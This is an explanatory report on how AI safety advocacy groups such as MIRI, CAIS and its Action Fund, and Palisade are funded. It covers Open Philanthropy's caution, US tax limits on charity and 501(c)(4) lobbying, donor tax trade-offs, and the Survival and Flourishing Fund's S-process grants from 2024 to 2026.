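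A count that circulated on the EA Forum in 2026 undercounted Coefficient Giving's grants for AI policy work. The writer found only three among 158 AI grants from 2025 on the funder's website. They went to the RAND Corporation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Training for Good, whose grant Open Philanthropy lists at $461,069. A commenter pointed out that the count had missed several grants of more than $1 million, including support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security, Global Shield, an AI governance program at Oxford and a center for AI journalism. The writer agreed that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method.

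Those five bring the number of policy grants to at least eight, about 5 percent of 158. That percentage depends on which funds are included. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, counted 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, because it included a second fund. The percentage also ignores grant size, so Training for Good counts the same as a think tank that received 25 times as much.

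More importantly, policy grants are different from advocacy grants. Most of the eight recipients study policy, train people or support journalists, and only the Global Shield grant had the word "advocacy" in its title. The corrected count shows that Open Philanthropy funded a good deal of policy work, but it barely changes the impression that advocacy received little. The writer's narrower claim that Open Philanthropy had made hardly any large grants to 501(c)(4)s also still held. The one notable exception was the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

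Meanwhile spending on research was rising fast. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* planned to give out roughly $40 million in five months of 2025, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Good Ventures paid for the Redwood collaborations through this call. MATS received about $4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and five times as much in 2025. (The forum writer put the 2025 figure at nearly $40 million, which may include money promised for later years.)

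Open Philanthropy admitted it had been slow to see that more capable AI systems made technical safety research more valuable, and said it was catching up. Part of the gap between research and advocacy in 2025 therefore came from a decision to support more research, which may not have involved any judgment about advocacy.

The MATS figures also support Open Philanthropy's argument that policy groups need a mix of donors. About 96 percent of the cash that MATS received in 2025 came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A training program for researchers can operate with funding that concentrated, but an organization trying to persuade senators could not easily do so, because opponents would call it the voice of one billionaire. Even a funder that wasn't worried about its own reputation might therefore give such an organization less than it would give MATS.

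### Legal limits, company ties and disagreement

Two explanations for Open Philanthropy's caution are based on statements by people who made or shaped the decisions. Moskovitz wrote about reputation, political risk and responsibility, and Muehlhauser wrote about the uncertainty that made Open Philanthropy slow to back particular measures. Critics and sympathizers have suggested other explanations, but there is less evidence for them.

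Legal limits do little to explain why Open Philanthropy held back from advocacy. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists Good Ventures as a private foundation with $7.94 billion in assets in 2024, and US tax law largely prevents private foundations from paying for lobbying. But Open Philanthropy could pay for it through a related organization, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which gave Americans for Responsible Innovation $2.9 million in 2024, according to Impala, a database of nonprofits. The law affected which organization the money came from, and perhaps how much was available, but did not rule out the grant. It was even less of an obstacle to funding MIRI, a charity that Good Ventures had funded before.

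Some critics suspect that Open Philanthropy went easy on AI companies because of its ties to them. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he was a board observer at Anthropic and an early donor to OpenAI. Coacci's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* put the OpenAI gift at $30 million and reported that the couple had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. After the transfer, they would not profit personally from the stake, but their philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

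There is no evidence that these ties influenced grants. Muehlhauser wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks for humanity, that their safety precautions were inadequate and that grantees should criticize them more often. He added that organizations funded by Open Philanthropy regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies opposed. Bias can affect a funder's judgment without anyone writing it down, and Moskovitz said he had not resolved the tension between supporting safety work at AI companies and helping them build dangerous systems. But the suspicion of bias is based on his position, while the explanations involving risk and uncertainty are based on what he and Muehlhauser said about their choices.

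Disagreement with the advocates is a better-supported explanation for Open Philanthropy's restraint, though it receives less attention. In the same interview, Moskovitz described people who wanted to pause AI as one subgroup within effective altruism, and pointed out that he had not signed their letter. He said Yudkowsky made many very confident statements, and called Open Philanthropy's rhetoric more measured. But he also expected very powerful AI soon, thought companies were moving too fast, and predicted that something "pretty bad" would happen. He disagreed with MIRI much more about the remedy and the tone than about the danger.

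Moskovitz's personal views were also about to matter more. He told Stratechery that he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's program officers but had lacked the time to argue his side. In 2025 he stepped down as chief executive of Asana, his software company, partly to concentrate on AI safety.

Nearly all the reasons for Open Philanthropy's caution for which there is good evidence therefore applied to MIRI. MIRI called for one specific measure, while Open Philanthropy was unsure which measures would help, and Moskovitz, its main donor, did not share MIRI's tone. Any large donor could also expect questions about Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Palisade raised fewer of these problems, and both received money. Moskovitz's reservations about MIRI did not stop him from giving it $10 million of his own in 2026, but in 2025 MIRI had no sign that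 the gift was coming.

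## Separate lobbying organizations and which donors can pay for them

A US charity that wants to lobby more than tax law allows charities to can set up a separate 501(c)(4) organization, as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did in 2023. But foundations and donor-advised funds can rarely give the new organization unrestricted money, and individuals who support it get no tax deduction. MIRI does its advocacy as a charity and has kept access to all of these donors.

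### How much lobbying a charity may do

By default, a charity must not let lobbying become a "substantial part" of what it does. The IRS, the US tax authority, weighs all the circumstances, including the money spent on lobbying and the time staff and volunteers give to it. It has never set a percentage limit. According to *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021), most tax practitioners advise that 3 to 5 percent of a charity's activities is safe. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. All its income then becomes taxable, and it owes a further 5 percent of what it spent on lobbying. Managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5 percent.

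Charities other than churches and private foundations can avoid this uncertainty by choosing a different test under section 501(h) of the tax code, which measures lobbying only by spending. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the limits. A charity can choose this test by filing a short form at any time during the year, and the choice stands until the charity revokes it.

| Annual spending on the charity's mission | Lobbying allowed |
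|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of spending above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of spending above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million |
| Above $17 million | $1 million |

If all of MIRI's 2026 budget of about $8 million counts as spending on its mission, its lobbying limit is $550,000 ($225,000 plus 5 percent of $6.5 million), or just under 7 percent of the budget. A charity of that size that spent $650,000 on lobbying would owe $25,000, a 25 percent tax on the extra $100,000. It would risk its tax exemption only if it lobbied excessively over a four-year period.

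The tax code also sets a smaller cap on grassroots lobbying, in which a charity asks the public to press legislators. A charity can spend only a quarter of its total lobbying limit this way, which is $137,500 for the $8 million charity. A group that relies on mass campaigns would reach that cap well before one that sends a few experts to meet senators.

Charities may not support or oppose election candidates at all, and one that does can lose its tax exemption. A 501(c)(4) organization may devote itself entirely to lobbying. It may also take part in election campaigns, as long as this is not its primary activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010).

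### Why most of MIRI's advocacy is not lobbying

The lobbying limits cover less activity than many people assume. Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) lists three required elements of direct lobbying: it must be a communication, be with a legislator, and express a view about specific legislation. Grassroots lobbying is aimed at the public and normally has to include a call to action, such as a request to write to a senator.

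A charity can therefore tell a senator or millions of readers that superintelligence would kill everyone, and none of this counts against its lobbying allowance. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide halt, but such a general argument is not a view about a particular bill. The same applies to most news and commentary of the kind AI StopWatch publishes. Research has further protection, because a charity may publish a nonpartisan analysis that reaches a conclusion about a bill if it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not directly urge them to act.

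MIRI has drafted a treaty. Treasury regulations treat a treaty as legislation only once the President's representative begins to negotiate it with other countries, so until then MIRI can promote its draft to anyone. It can also ask government agencies to change their own rules, because a regulation is not legislation. For the same reason, much of the quiet policy work that Open Philanthropy preferred, such as advice on export controls, falls outside the definition of lobbying.

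MIRI's plan to give politicians ready-made legislative packages is more likely to count as lobbying. A specific proposal counts as legislation even if nobody has introduced it as a bill, so MIRI would be lobbying if it met with a legislator and urged them to adopt one, and the staff time spent preparing for the meeting would also count. But MIRI could spend about a sixth of its $3.2 million outreach budget on lobbying and stay within the limit.

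### What foundations and donor-advised funds can give

A private foundation, such as Good Ventures, is a charity usually funded by one person or family. Under a Treasury regulation reproduced on FindLaw, it must pay an excise tax on any money it spends on lobbying, including grants it earmarks for that purpose.

If a foundation gives a charity general support, which can be used for any purpose, and has no agreement that the charity will lobby with it, the foundation has not paid for lobbying, even if the charity later spends some of the money that way. That spending is subject to the charity's own lobbying limit. A foundation can also fund a specific project that includes lobbying, up to the cost of the rest of the project. If a $500,000 project includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000.

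This is why Good Ventures could give general support to Palisade, which lobbies, and could legally have given it to MIRI after 2023.

Foundations may also give to a 501(c)(4), but only for charitable work other than lobbying. They must check the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement on how it will use the money, collect reports and tell the IRS about the grant. Many avoid these requirements by giving only to charities. A grant for a 501(c)(4)'s research can still help it lobby indirectly, because the group can then spend more of its other income on lobbying, but that income must come from sources other than foundations.

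Donor-advised funds face similar restrictions because the charity that holds the account makes the grant. It must supervise any grant to a 501(c)(4) and ensure that the money serves charitable purposes, and most of these charities decline to make such grants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a charity that gives unrestricted money to a lobbying group must generally count the gift as its own lobbying, up to the amount the group spends on lobbying. A charity that has chosen the spending test may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, even if it holds billions of dollars in thousands of accounts. Donors cannot take money back out of these accounts to give to a lobbying group.

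Individuals, companies and other 501(c)(4)s can give freely. Very rich donors can therefore get around the restrictions by giving personally or by setting up their own 501(c)(4). Open Philanthropy did this with the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which also lobbies directly. According to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying disclosures, the fund filed two reports for the second quarter of 2026, each showing $110,000 paid to one lobbying firm. The reports list no subject, so the lobbying may have concerned causes other than AI.

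### What a donor gives up

Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, so a dollar given to one costs the donor more than a dollar given to a charity. The forum writer who counted Coefficient Giving's policy grants in 2026 suggested comparing gifts that cost the donor the same after tax. The writer's example was a donor with $5 million of income who gives a charity $1 million in cash.

Two rules that took effect in 2026 reduce the value of the deduction. According to the IRS's *Form 1040-ES* (2026), donors who itemize can deduct only charitable giving above 0.5 percent of their income. This donor therefore saves no tax on the first $25,000 and can deduct the remaining $975,000. The second rule cuts itemized deductions by 5.4 percent for single people with taxable incomes above $640,600 and married couples with taxable incomes above $768,700. A deduction that would have saved 37 percent of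 its value, the top income tax rate, now saves 35 percent (37 percent of 94.6 percent). Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction* describes this as a 35 percent cap.

The donor saves 35 percent of $975,000, or $341,250, so the $1 million gift costs $658,750 after tax. A gift of $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) would cost the same. The donor should prefer the 501(c)(4) only if each dollar does at least 1.5 times as much good there as at the charity.

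The $25,000 is usually lost for good. Taylor explains in *Ask the Editor, March 20* that donors can carry it into a later year only if they already have other charitable deductions to carry forward, for example because they gave more than 60 percent of their income in cash. This donor gave only 20 percent. The 0.5 percent rule applies once to the whole year's giving, so a donor who had already given $25,000 to other charities would save 35 percent on the full $1 million.

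State tax makes the charity more attractive. If a state taxed income at 10 percent and allowed a deduction for the whole gift, the donor would save another $100,000. The lower state tax would not reduce the donor's federal deduction for state and local taxes, because the IRS (2026) limits that deduction to $10,000 at this level of income and the donor would still owe the state far more than that.

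Gifts of shares widen the difference further. A donor who sold $1 million in shares that had cost almost nothing would pay 20 percent in capital gains tax and 3.8 percent in tax on investment income, keeping $762,000. Giving the shares to a charity instead avoids the tax on the gain and brings a deduction for their full value if the donor has held them for more than a year. The deduction saves $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $420,750. The donor could also give shares to a 501(c)(4) without paying tax on the gain, but would get no deduction. For the same cost, the 501(c)(4) would receive about $552,000 in shares, or $420,750 if it could accept only cash.

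| Donor's situation | Gift to a 501(c)(4) that costs as much as $1 million to a charity |
|---|---|
| Cash, federal tax only | $658,750 |
| Cash, after $25,000 of other charitable gifts that year | $650,000 |
| Cash, with a fully deductible 10% state tax | $558,750 |
| Shares that cost almost nothing, given as shares | about $552,000 |
| The same shares, sold first for the 501(c)(4) | $420,750 |

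A 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections may owe tax when it sells donated shares. According to the Congressional Research Service, such groups owe tax on the smaller of their political spending and their net investment income.

Smaller donors lose much less by giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a charity. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 in a year gets no deduction, because only gifts above 0.5 percent of income, in this case $15,000, are deductible. The gift therefore costs the same either way. People who take the standard deduction can deduct at most $1,000 in gifts to charities, or $2,000 for a couple. The lost deduction is a serious cost mainly for the few donors who can give hundreds of thousands of dollars at a time, and lobbying groups depend heavily on these donors.

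### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

CAIS created its Action Fund in July 2023, and federal lobbying records list the fund from September 11 of that year. According to Cause IQ, Dan Hendrycks, who also runs CAIS, is the fund's unpaid president, and its director, Varun Krovi, earned $80,208 in 2023.

CAIS is much larger than the Action Fund. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists its 2024 revenue as $10.2 million and its operating budget as $7.2 million. Its major funders include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust, and no single funder supplied half of its revenue. Both manage donor-advised funds, which can give easily to CAIS but only with difficulty to the Action Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both organizations, but the Action Fund does not have to publish the names of its other donors.

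The usual reason to create a 501(c)(4) is to lobby more than a charity can, but the Action Fund has done so little lobbying that CAIS could have done it itself. The forum writer put the Action Fund's 2025 lobbying spending at $310,000. Under the spending test, CAIS could have spent $510,000 on lobbying with its budget of $7.2 million. The comparison is approximate because lobbying disclosures and tax law define lobbying differently. Unless CAIS expected its lobbying to grow, the legal limit can't have been the only reason to keep a second organization.

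A second organization also lets a group separate its advocacy from its research. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund brings lawmakers together with business leaders, national security experts and engineers to discuss US leadership in AI and threats to national security, while CAIS publishes research. Donors who want to support only the research can give to CAIS with less worry about paying for lobbying. But meetings like the Action Fund's often involve no specific legislation, so a charity could hold many of them with tax-deductible donations.

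Two organizations also have to raise money separately, and the Action Fund seems to have found this harder than CAIS did. CAIS took in about $3 million more in 2024 than its operating budget. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee, 2025), an October 2025 forum post, reproduced a list of policy groups and their finances that described the Action Fund as actively looking for funding. CAIS could not simply give the Action Fund its surplus, because an unrestricted gift could count toward CAIS's own lobbying limit.

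Neither MIRI nor Palisade has a known separate lobbying organization in the United States. Palisade lobbies under its own name, according to Legis1. ControlAI's American side is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't need a separate lobbying organization. It has never had a US research charity whose foundation grants it might want to protect.

### How much the lobbying groups spend

The forum writer also claimed that the Action Fund's $310,000 was the most that any AI safety 501(c)(4) spent on lobbying in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation almost certainly spent more. A U.S. Senate disclosure report (2024) shows the group spent $230,000 in one quarter of 2024, and Legis1 puts its total at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026.

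That total may count some money twice, because a lobbying group and the firms it hires both report the firms' fees. The three firms that Americans for Responsible Innovation had hired before 2026 received $980,000. Subtracting all of that leaves $1.83 million, or about $260,000 a quarter up to the end of 2025, close to the figure in the 2024 report. At that rate, the group spent about $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as the Action Fund.

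The claim might still hold among groups concerned mainly with extinction. That would exclude Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on many AI issues, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing sexual images without consent. The Action Fund may have been the largest of the remaining groups, although the Center for AI Policy reported $74,165 for one quarter of 2025, nearly the Action Fund's rate.

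Either way, the sums are small compared with what AI companies spend. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of lobbyists helped Big Tech rack up victories* (2026). That total covers much besides AI, but even a tenth of it would be more than twice what Americans for Responsible Innovation probably spent.

### Legal form or dislike of advocacy

The forum writer used the gap in spending to argue that individuals should give to 501(c)(4)s because institutions cannot or will not. Most foundations and donor-advised funds face legal obstacles to funding them. Coefficient Giving could pay for lobbying but worried about its reputation. Individuals had neither problem, so the writer thought their money would achieve more at a lobbying group than as another research grant. Eevee had made a similar argument in October 2025, reasoning that large foundations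 could more easily fill funding gaps at charities.

The writer compared the Action Fund's $310,000 with grants of more than $30 million to FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit, and nearly $40 million to MATS. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the $310,000 is what the Action Fund reported spending on lobbying, while the other figures are money the research groups raised. The Action Fund raised more than twice that amount in its first months alone. But even with comparable figures, the research groups would have had many times as much.

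A commenter replied that the division between research and advocacy mattered more than the one between charities and 501(c)(4)s. MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, all do advocacy as charities. The commenter thought all of them were short of money, except perhaps MIRI, because most large funders disliked advocacy about extinction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was one of the few exceptions. The writer agreed that the distinction between research and advocacy was more fundamental, but still expected 501(c)(4)s to be more short of money because fewer kinds of donors could support them. The commenter accepted that 501(c)(4)s had a legal disadvantage but doubted that it made much difference in practice.

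Neither had budget figures that could settle the point. The commenter also favored advocacy, and groups of every kind say they need more money. But the commenter's position fits better with what is known about individual groups.

Legal form cannot be the main obstacle to funding, because 501(c)(4)s with different messages have not struggled equally. Open Philanthropy gave Americans for Responsible Innovation such large grants, for both its lobbying and its charitable work, that it was described in the list Eevee reproduced as less short of money than others. Several other groups with 501(c)(4) organizations, including the Action Fund and the AI Policy Network, were listed as still looking for money. Open Philanthropy had a legal way to pay for lobbying and used it for a group whose message it found acceptable.

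Charities provide a second comparison. Foundations could give MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI unrestricted support, and each group could do a great deal of advocacy before reaching its lobbying limit, so legal limits on foundations would not explain any shortage of money at these groups.

Legal form matters more for donors who are rich but not rich enough to set up their own lobbying fund. Someone who has already put their giving money in a donor-advised fund may have no practical way to support the Action Fund, but could still support MIRI's public campaign. This gives an advocacy group a good reason to remain a charity as long as the legal limit allows as much lobbying as it needs to do.

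The commenter added that advocacy might not be short of money a year later. Some 501(c)(4)s were already raising far more than the Action Fund ever had. Public First Action, which is tied to groups that spend on elections, had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

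## 2024 and 2025: the Survival and Flourishing Fund steps in

While Open Philanthropy held back, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended about $6 million a year, all of it from Jaan Tallinn, for six groups that do at least some advocacy on AI. In 2024 most of it went to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and its Action Fund. MIRI received only $54,000 that year and $1.607 million in 2025. The 2025 amount was still only about 37 percent of what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI annually in 2020 and 2021.

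### How the S-process divides the money

In the S-process, SFF's evaluators estimate the value of giving each applicant another dollar, which normally falls as the applicant receives more.

In an invented example, Tallinn has $600,000 to give and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally. A research lab and a campaign have applied. The evaluators score each successive $100,000 an applicant might receive, and Ana thinks the campaign is useless.

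| Payment to the applicant | Ana: lab | Ana: campaign | Ben: lab | Ben: campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Second $100,000 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Third $100,000 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

If they take turns, Ana gives her three payments to the lab. Ben gives his first two to the campaign. On his last turn, a third payment to the campaign is worth 3 to him and a fourth payment to the lab is worth 4, so he chooses the lab. The lab ends up with $400,000 and the campaign with $200,000.

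In practice, the evaluators do not take strict turns. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Tallinn states how much he values letting each evaluator direct additional money, and the evaluators revise their scores as they talk to each other. In 2025, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

A committee that required unanimous support would have rejected the campaign. Averaging the scores would also hurt the campaign if most evaluators agreed with Ana. With five evaluators like Ana and one like Ben, the campaign's first payment would score 1.5 on average and the lab's fourth would score 3.2, so the lab would get $400,000 before the campaign got anything. Under the S-process, Ben would still control about a sixth of the money and could spend it on the campaign.

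SFF deliberately favors projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone mildly likes. That helps groups such as MIRI, because people who know the field well disagree about whether a public campaign to halt AI development is useful, hopeless or harmful. It also means that one evaluator's misjudgment can lead SFF to misspend a lot of money.

A single enthusiastic evaluator faces some checks. Evaluators can publicly disown a recommendation. They disowned two in 2025, neither for any of the six advocacy groups. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, also asks outside organizations for their opinions on proposed grants. These opinions are not binding, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*. SFC had earlier led some evaluators to believe that the panel could veto grants, which SFC's chief executive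 called a miscommunication.

The S-process also favors groups that other funders have neglected, because evaluators may see little use in giving more money to a well-funded organization, even one they admire. MATS, which already had about $20 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures that year, received only $289,000 from SFF's 2025 round. Even if SFF's evaluators had no general preference for advocacy, SFF could therefore fund advocacy that Open Philanthropy passed over.

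### What Tallinn wants to fund

Tallinn publishes his priorities to guide the evaluators, who may also recommend grants outside them. He has proposed certification of data centers, speed limits on AI development, committees that could veto training runs, and a global off-switch. These require laws or agreements between governments, so a donor who wants them has a reason to fund people who can persuade officials and voters. The off-switch is close to what MIRI asked governments to build when it turned to advocacy.

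One reader of these proposals thought a veto committee would be unworkable as long as outsiders had no way to pressure AI companies. If that is right, it strengthens the case for funding campaigns, because they are meant to create that pressure.

Tallinn also had less reason than Dustin Moskovitz to worry about being associated with this work. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so a grant to MIRI was unlikely to surprise anyone who knew his history. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, also lists him as a board member of CAIS. He was therefore funding an organization he helped oversee, which makes CAIS's grants weaker evidence than MIRI's or Palisade's that SFF was open to groups outside his own circle.

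The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) treats advocacy as an ordinary thing to fund. It invited applications for policy and legislative advocacy in its 2026 rounds on climate change and animal welfare. In the same announcement, it quoted CAIS's one-sentence statement on extinction.

### The grants of 2024 and 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended more in both 2024 and 2025 than it had planned. It expected to distribute $19.86 million from its 2024 round, compared with an earlier estimate of $5 million to $15 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million.

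The Survival and Flourishing Fund also created an Initiative Committee in 2024, which makes grants without waiting for applications. The table combines the committee's grants with those from the S-process, as the fund lists them. For comparison, the table includes the AI Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls on AI, and Encode, a youth-founded group that campaigns for AI laws.

| Group | 2024 round | 2024 Initiative Committee | 2025 round | 2026 Main Round |
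|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $54,000 | none listed | $1,607,000 | none listed |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | none listed | $1,133,000 | $1,842,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $1,300,000 | $289,000 | $492,000 |
| CAIS Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $1,000,000 | $772,000 | none listed |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $300,000 | $1,635,000 | none listed |
| Encode | $50,000 | none listed | $516,000 | none listed |

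The six groups received $6.2 million in 2024 and $5.95 million in 2025, so SFF did not increase its support for them as a whole. What changed was who received it. CAIS and the Action Fund had more than 80 percent of the money in 2024 and less than a fifth in 2025. (SFF also supported the Center for AI Policy in 2024.)

The Action Fund's total fell by about 70 percent, which helps explain why it was looking for money in October 2025. CAIS did slightly better than the table shows. SFF normally considers only applicants that already have a Speculation Grant, a quick advance on whatever the evaluators later recommend. CAIS had already been awarded $433,911 this way. The evaluators recommended $289,000, but SFF's rules let CAIS keep the larger sum.

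MIRI's grant grew thirtyfold between the 2024 and 2025 rounds. In 2024 MIRI had two years of reserves and called off its appeal, so an evaluator could have approved of its work and still seen little need to fund it. By the 2025 round it was a year closer to needing donations. Some of the evaluators had also changed, but at least two had not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Nell Watson as evaluators, and both served again in 2025.

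MIRI received the third-largest award in the 2025 round, after the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and the AI Policy Institute. Palisade received the sixth largest.

### The three tracks

SFF divides its evaluators into three tracks. In 2025 six people served on the Main Track, which covers everything SFF cares about. Three served on the Freedom Track, which focuses on preventing AI from concentrating authority, and three on the Fairness Track, which focuses on using AI to empower disadvantaged people. SFF also allocated some money through an artificial evaluator whose scores were the average of everyone else's.

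| Group | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $210,000 | $78,000 | $0 | $0 |
| CAIS Action Fund | $445,000 | $228,000 | $0 | $98,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 |
| Encode | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 |

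The track names don't reliably indicate what their evaluators funded, because evaluators could support applicants from any track, and SFF reported that they did so extensively. Freedom Track evaluators directed $13.99 million, although applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million in the whole round. MIRI's $1.561 million therefore doesn't mean that SFF regarded its work as a defense of freedom.

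The Freedom Track consisted of Mowshowitz, Watson and one anonymous evaluator, so at most three people accounted for 97 percent of MIRI's award, apart from any adjustment by Tallinn. Palisade and the AI Policy Institute had broader support, from two tracks and from the averaged scores.

MIRI's award also depended on how much money Tallinn let these three people direct. SFF had estimated that the Freedom Track would distribute $2 million to $4 million. If Tallinn had kept to that range, MIRI would probably have received much less. MIRI received nothing based on the averaged scores, but that is weak evidence that most evaluators opposed it. They may have thought that the Freedom Track's money was enough.

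Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were both Main Track evaluators in 2025. SFF's announcement breaks the awards down by track, not by evaluator, so readers can't tell from the Main Track's $46,000 for MIRI whether Bourgon or Soares scored their own organization, or what the other four evaluators thought of it.

### Matching pledges

In 2025, SFF introduced matching pledges, which made up all of MIRI's award that year and all but $10,000 of Palisade's $1.133 million. Applicants could ask to receive some or all of their award this way. They chose a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 of SFF money for each dollar that others gave. MIRI chose a one-for-one match and a deadline of December 31, 2025, so it had to raise $1.607 million from other donors by then to receive its full award. Palisade chose the same rate and had three months longer.

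Asking for a matching grant improved an applicant's chances, because SFF's algorithm counted the good that the required outside money would do as well as the good from SFF's own money. A group that had to raise a dollar for every dollar from SFF therefore looked like a better use of Tallinn's money than the same group with a grant that required no match.

The weakness of this method is that the boost overstates what the pledge achieves to the extent that donors would have given the money anyway, whether to the same group or another. For example, a donor who gives MIRI $10,000 to trigger a match might otherwise have given MIRI the same amount, or given it to Palisade, which was raising money for its own match over much the same period.

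The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) hoped that matching would bring in a wider range of funders, encourage people who wanted to give more, and make its grantees more independent. It also sought a wider range of funders through *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommended grants for other donors to make beyond what Tallinn was providing.

When MIRI advertised its match, forum readers discussed whether the match would change how much MIRI received. One reader thought this was plausible because MIRI still seemed far from raising $1.6 million. The reader pointed out that if MIRI were going to reach that figure anyway, one more donation would not bring in more from SFF.

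Someone who worked part-time for SFF replied that the pledge was meant to be a real condition and that any money MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn. This person guessed that MIRI would have received "less, but not a lot less" in the 2025 round if it had never asked for a match, and expected the difference to be larger in future because SFF wanted to reward applicants for asking. A failed appeal might also make SFF less enthusiastic about MIRI the next time.

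The match was therefore real for a donor deciding whether to give in December 2025, as long as MIRI might fall short. For MIRI, asking for a match looks more like a gamble. If it could have had $1.4 million outright, asking for a match would have gained it about $200,000 but put the entire $1.6 million at risk. MIRI did meet the match through its public appeal that month, and a match can itself attract donors.

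It is less clear whether the match increased total spending on AI safety. Tallinn could have used returned money for other grants, so triggering the match may have partly moved his money to MIRI from something else. But SFF has no fixed budget, since Tallinn decides how much to give after seeing the applications and the evaluators' work, and he might not have spent the returned money soon.

### The 2026 round and the risk of relying on Tallinn

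Tallinn's wealth has been closely connected with ether, the cryptocurrency that also paid for much of MIRI's earlier growth. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022) describes a commitment to give away each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price. In 2021 that price was $718.11, which made the minimum $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million. Because the minimum would fall with the price of ether, replacing MIRI's earlier cryptocurrency donors with SFF did little to protect it from a fall in the cryptocurrency market.

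*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* limited the commitment to 2020 through 2024, so grantees had no protection from it in 2025. His record is more reassuring than the formula, because SFF exceeded the top of its estimate in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its funding grew from about $2 million in its first round in 2019 to $63.64 million in the 2026 Main Round, which had an estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

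Grantees could also lose their funding even if Tallinn's fortune holds up. SFF changes its evaluators from round to round and warns applicants that past funding does not guarantee more. Because one enthusiastic evaluator can get a group funded, the group can lose its support when that person leaves or turns to something else. CAIS lost three-quarters of its S-process funding between 2024 and 2025, even though the round as a whole grew by about three-quarters. An organization can use such money for a project with a fixed end, but hiring permanent staff with it is risky.

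The 2026 list includes no grants for MIRI's own work, the Action Fund, the AI Policy Institute or Encode. These groups may not have applied, and SFF warns that its list can be incomplete, so the missing grants don't establish that evaluators rejected them. MIRI also needed SFF's money less in a year when Moskovitz personally gave it $10 million. SFF did recommend $851,000 for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, two projects that receive their money through MIRI.

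By 2026, Tallinn was no longer the only funder. SFF lists Moskovitz beside him on about 70 of that year's grants, and Moskovitz's shares add up to roughly $29 million. The remaining amount, about $35 million, is close to what Tallinn provided in 2025, so nearly all of the growth came from Moskovitz.

Tallinn's contribution to Palisade fell from $1.133 million to $482,000, but Moskovitz more than made up for the drop by adding $1.36 million. PauseAI Global received $1.017 million from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz. CAIS received money only from Tallinn, but so did several research organizations, including the AI evaluator METR, so this is not a sign that Moskovitz was avoiding advocacy.

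SFF's evaluators now made many of Moskovitz's funding decisions, somewhat like the independent body he had once considered. But SFF's public list showed his name next to PauseAI's.

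## 2025: the Center for AI Policy closes for lack of money

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for two years, then stopped most of its work in June 2025 because it had run out of money. Most of the large AI safety funders had turned it down, partly because of its own mistakes. It had been an advocacy group from the start, so nobody could object that it was a research institute doing work it wasn't suited to. The refusals therefore suggest that funders didn't distrust only researchers who turned to advocacy.

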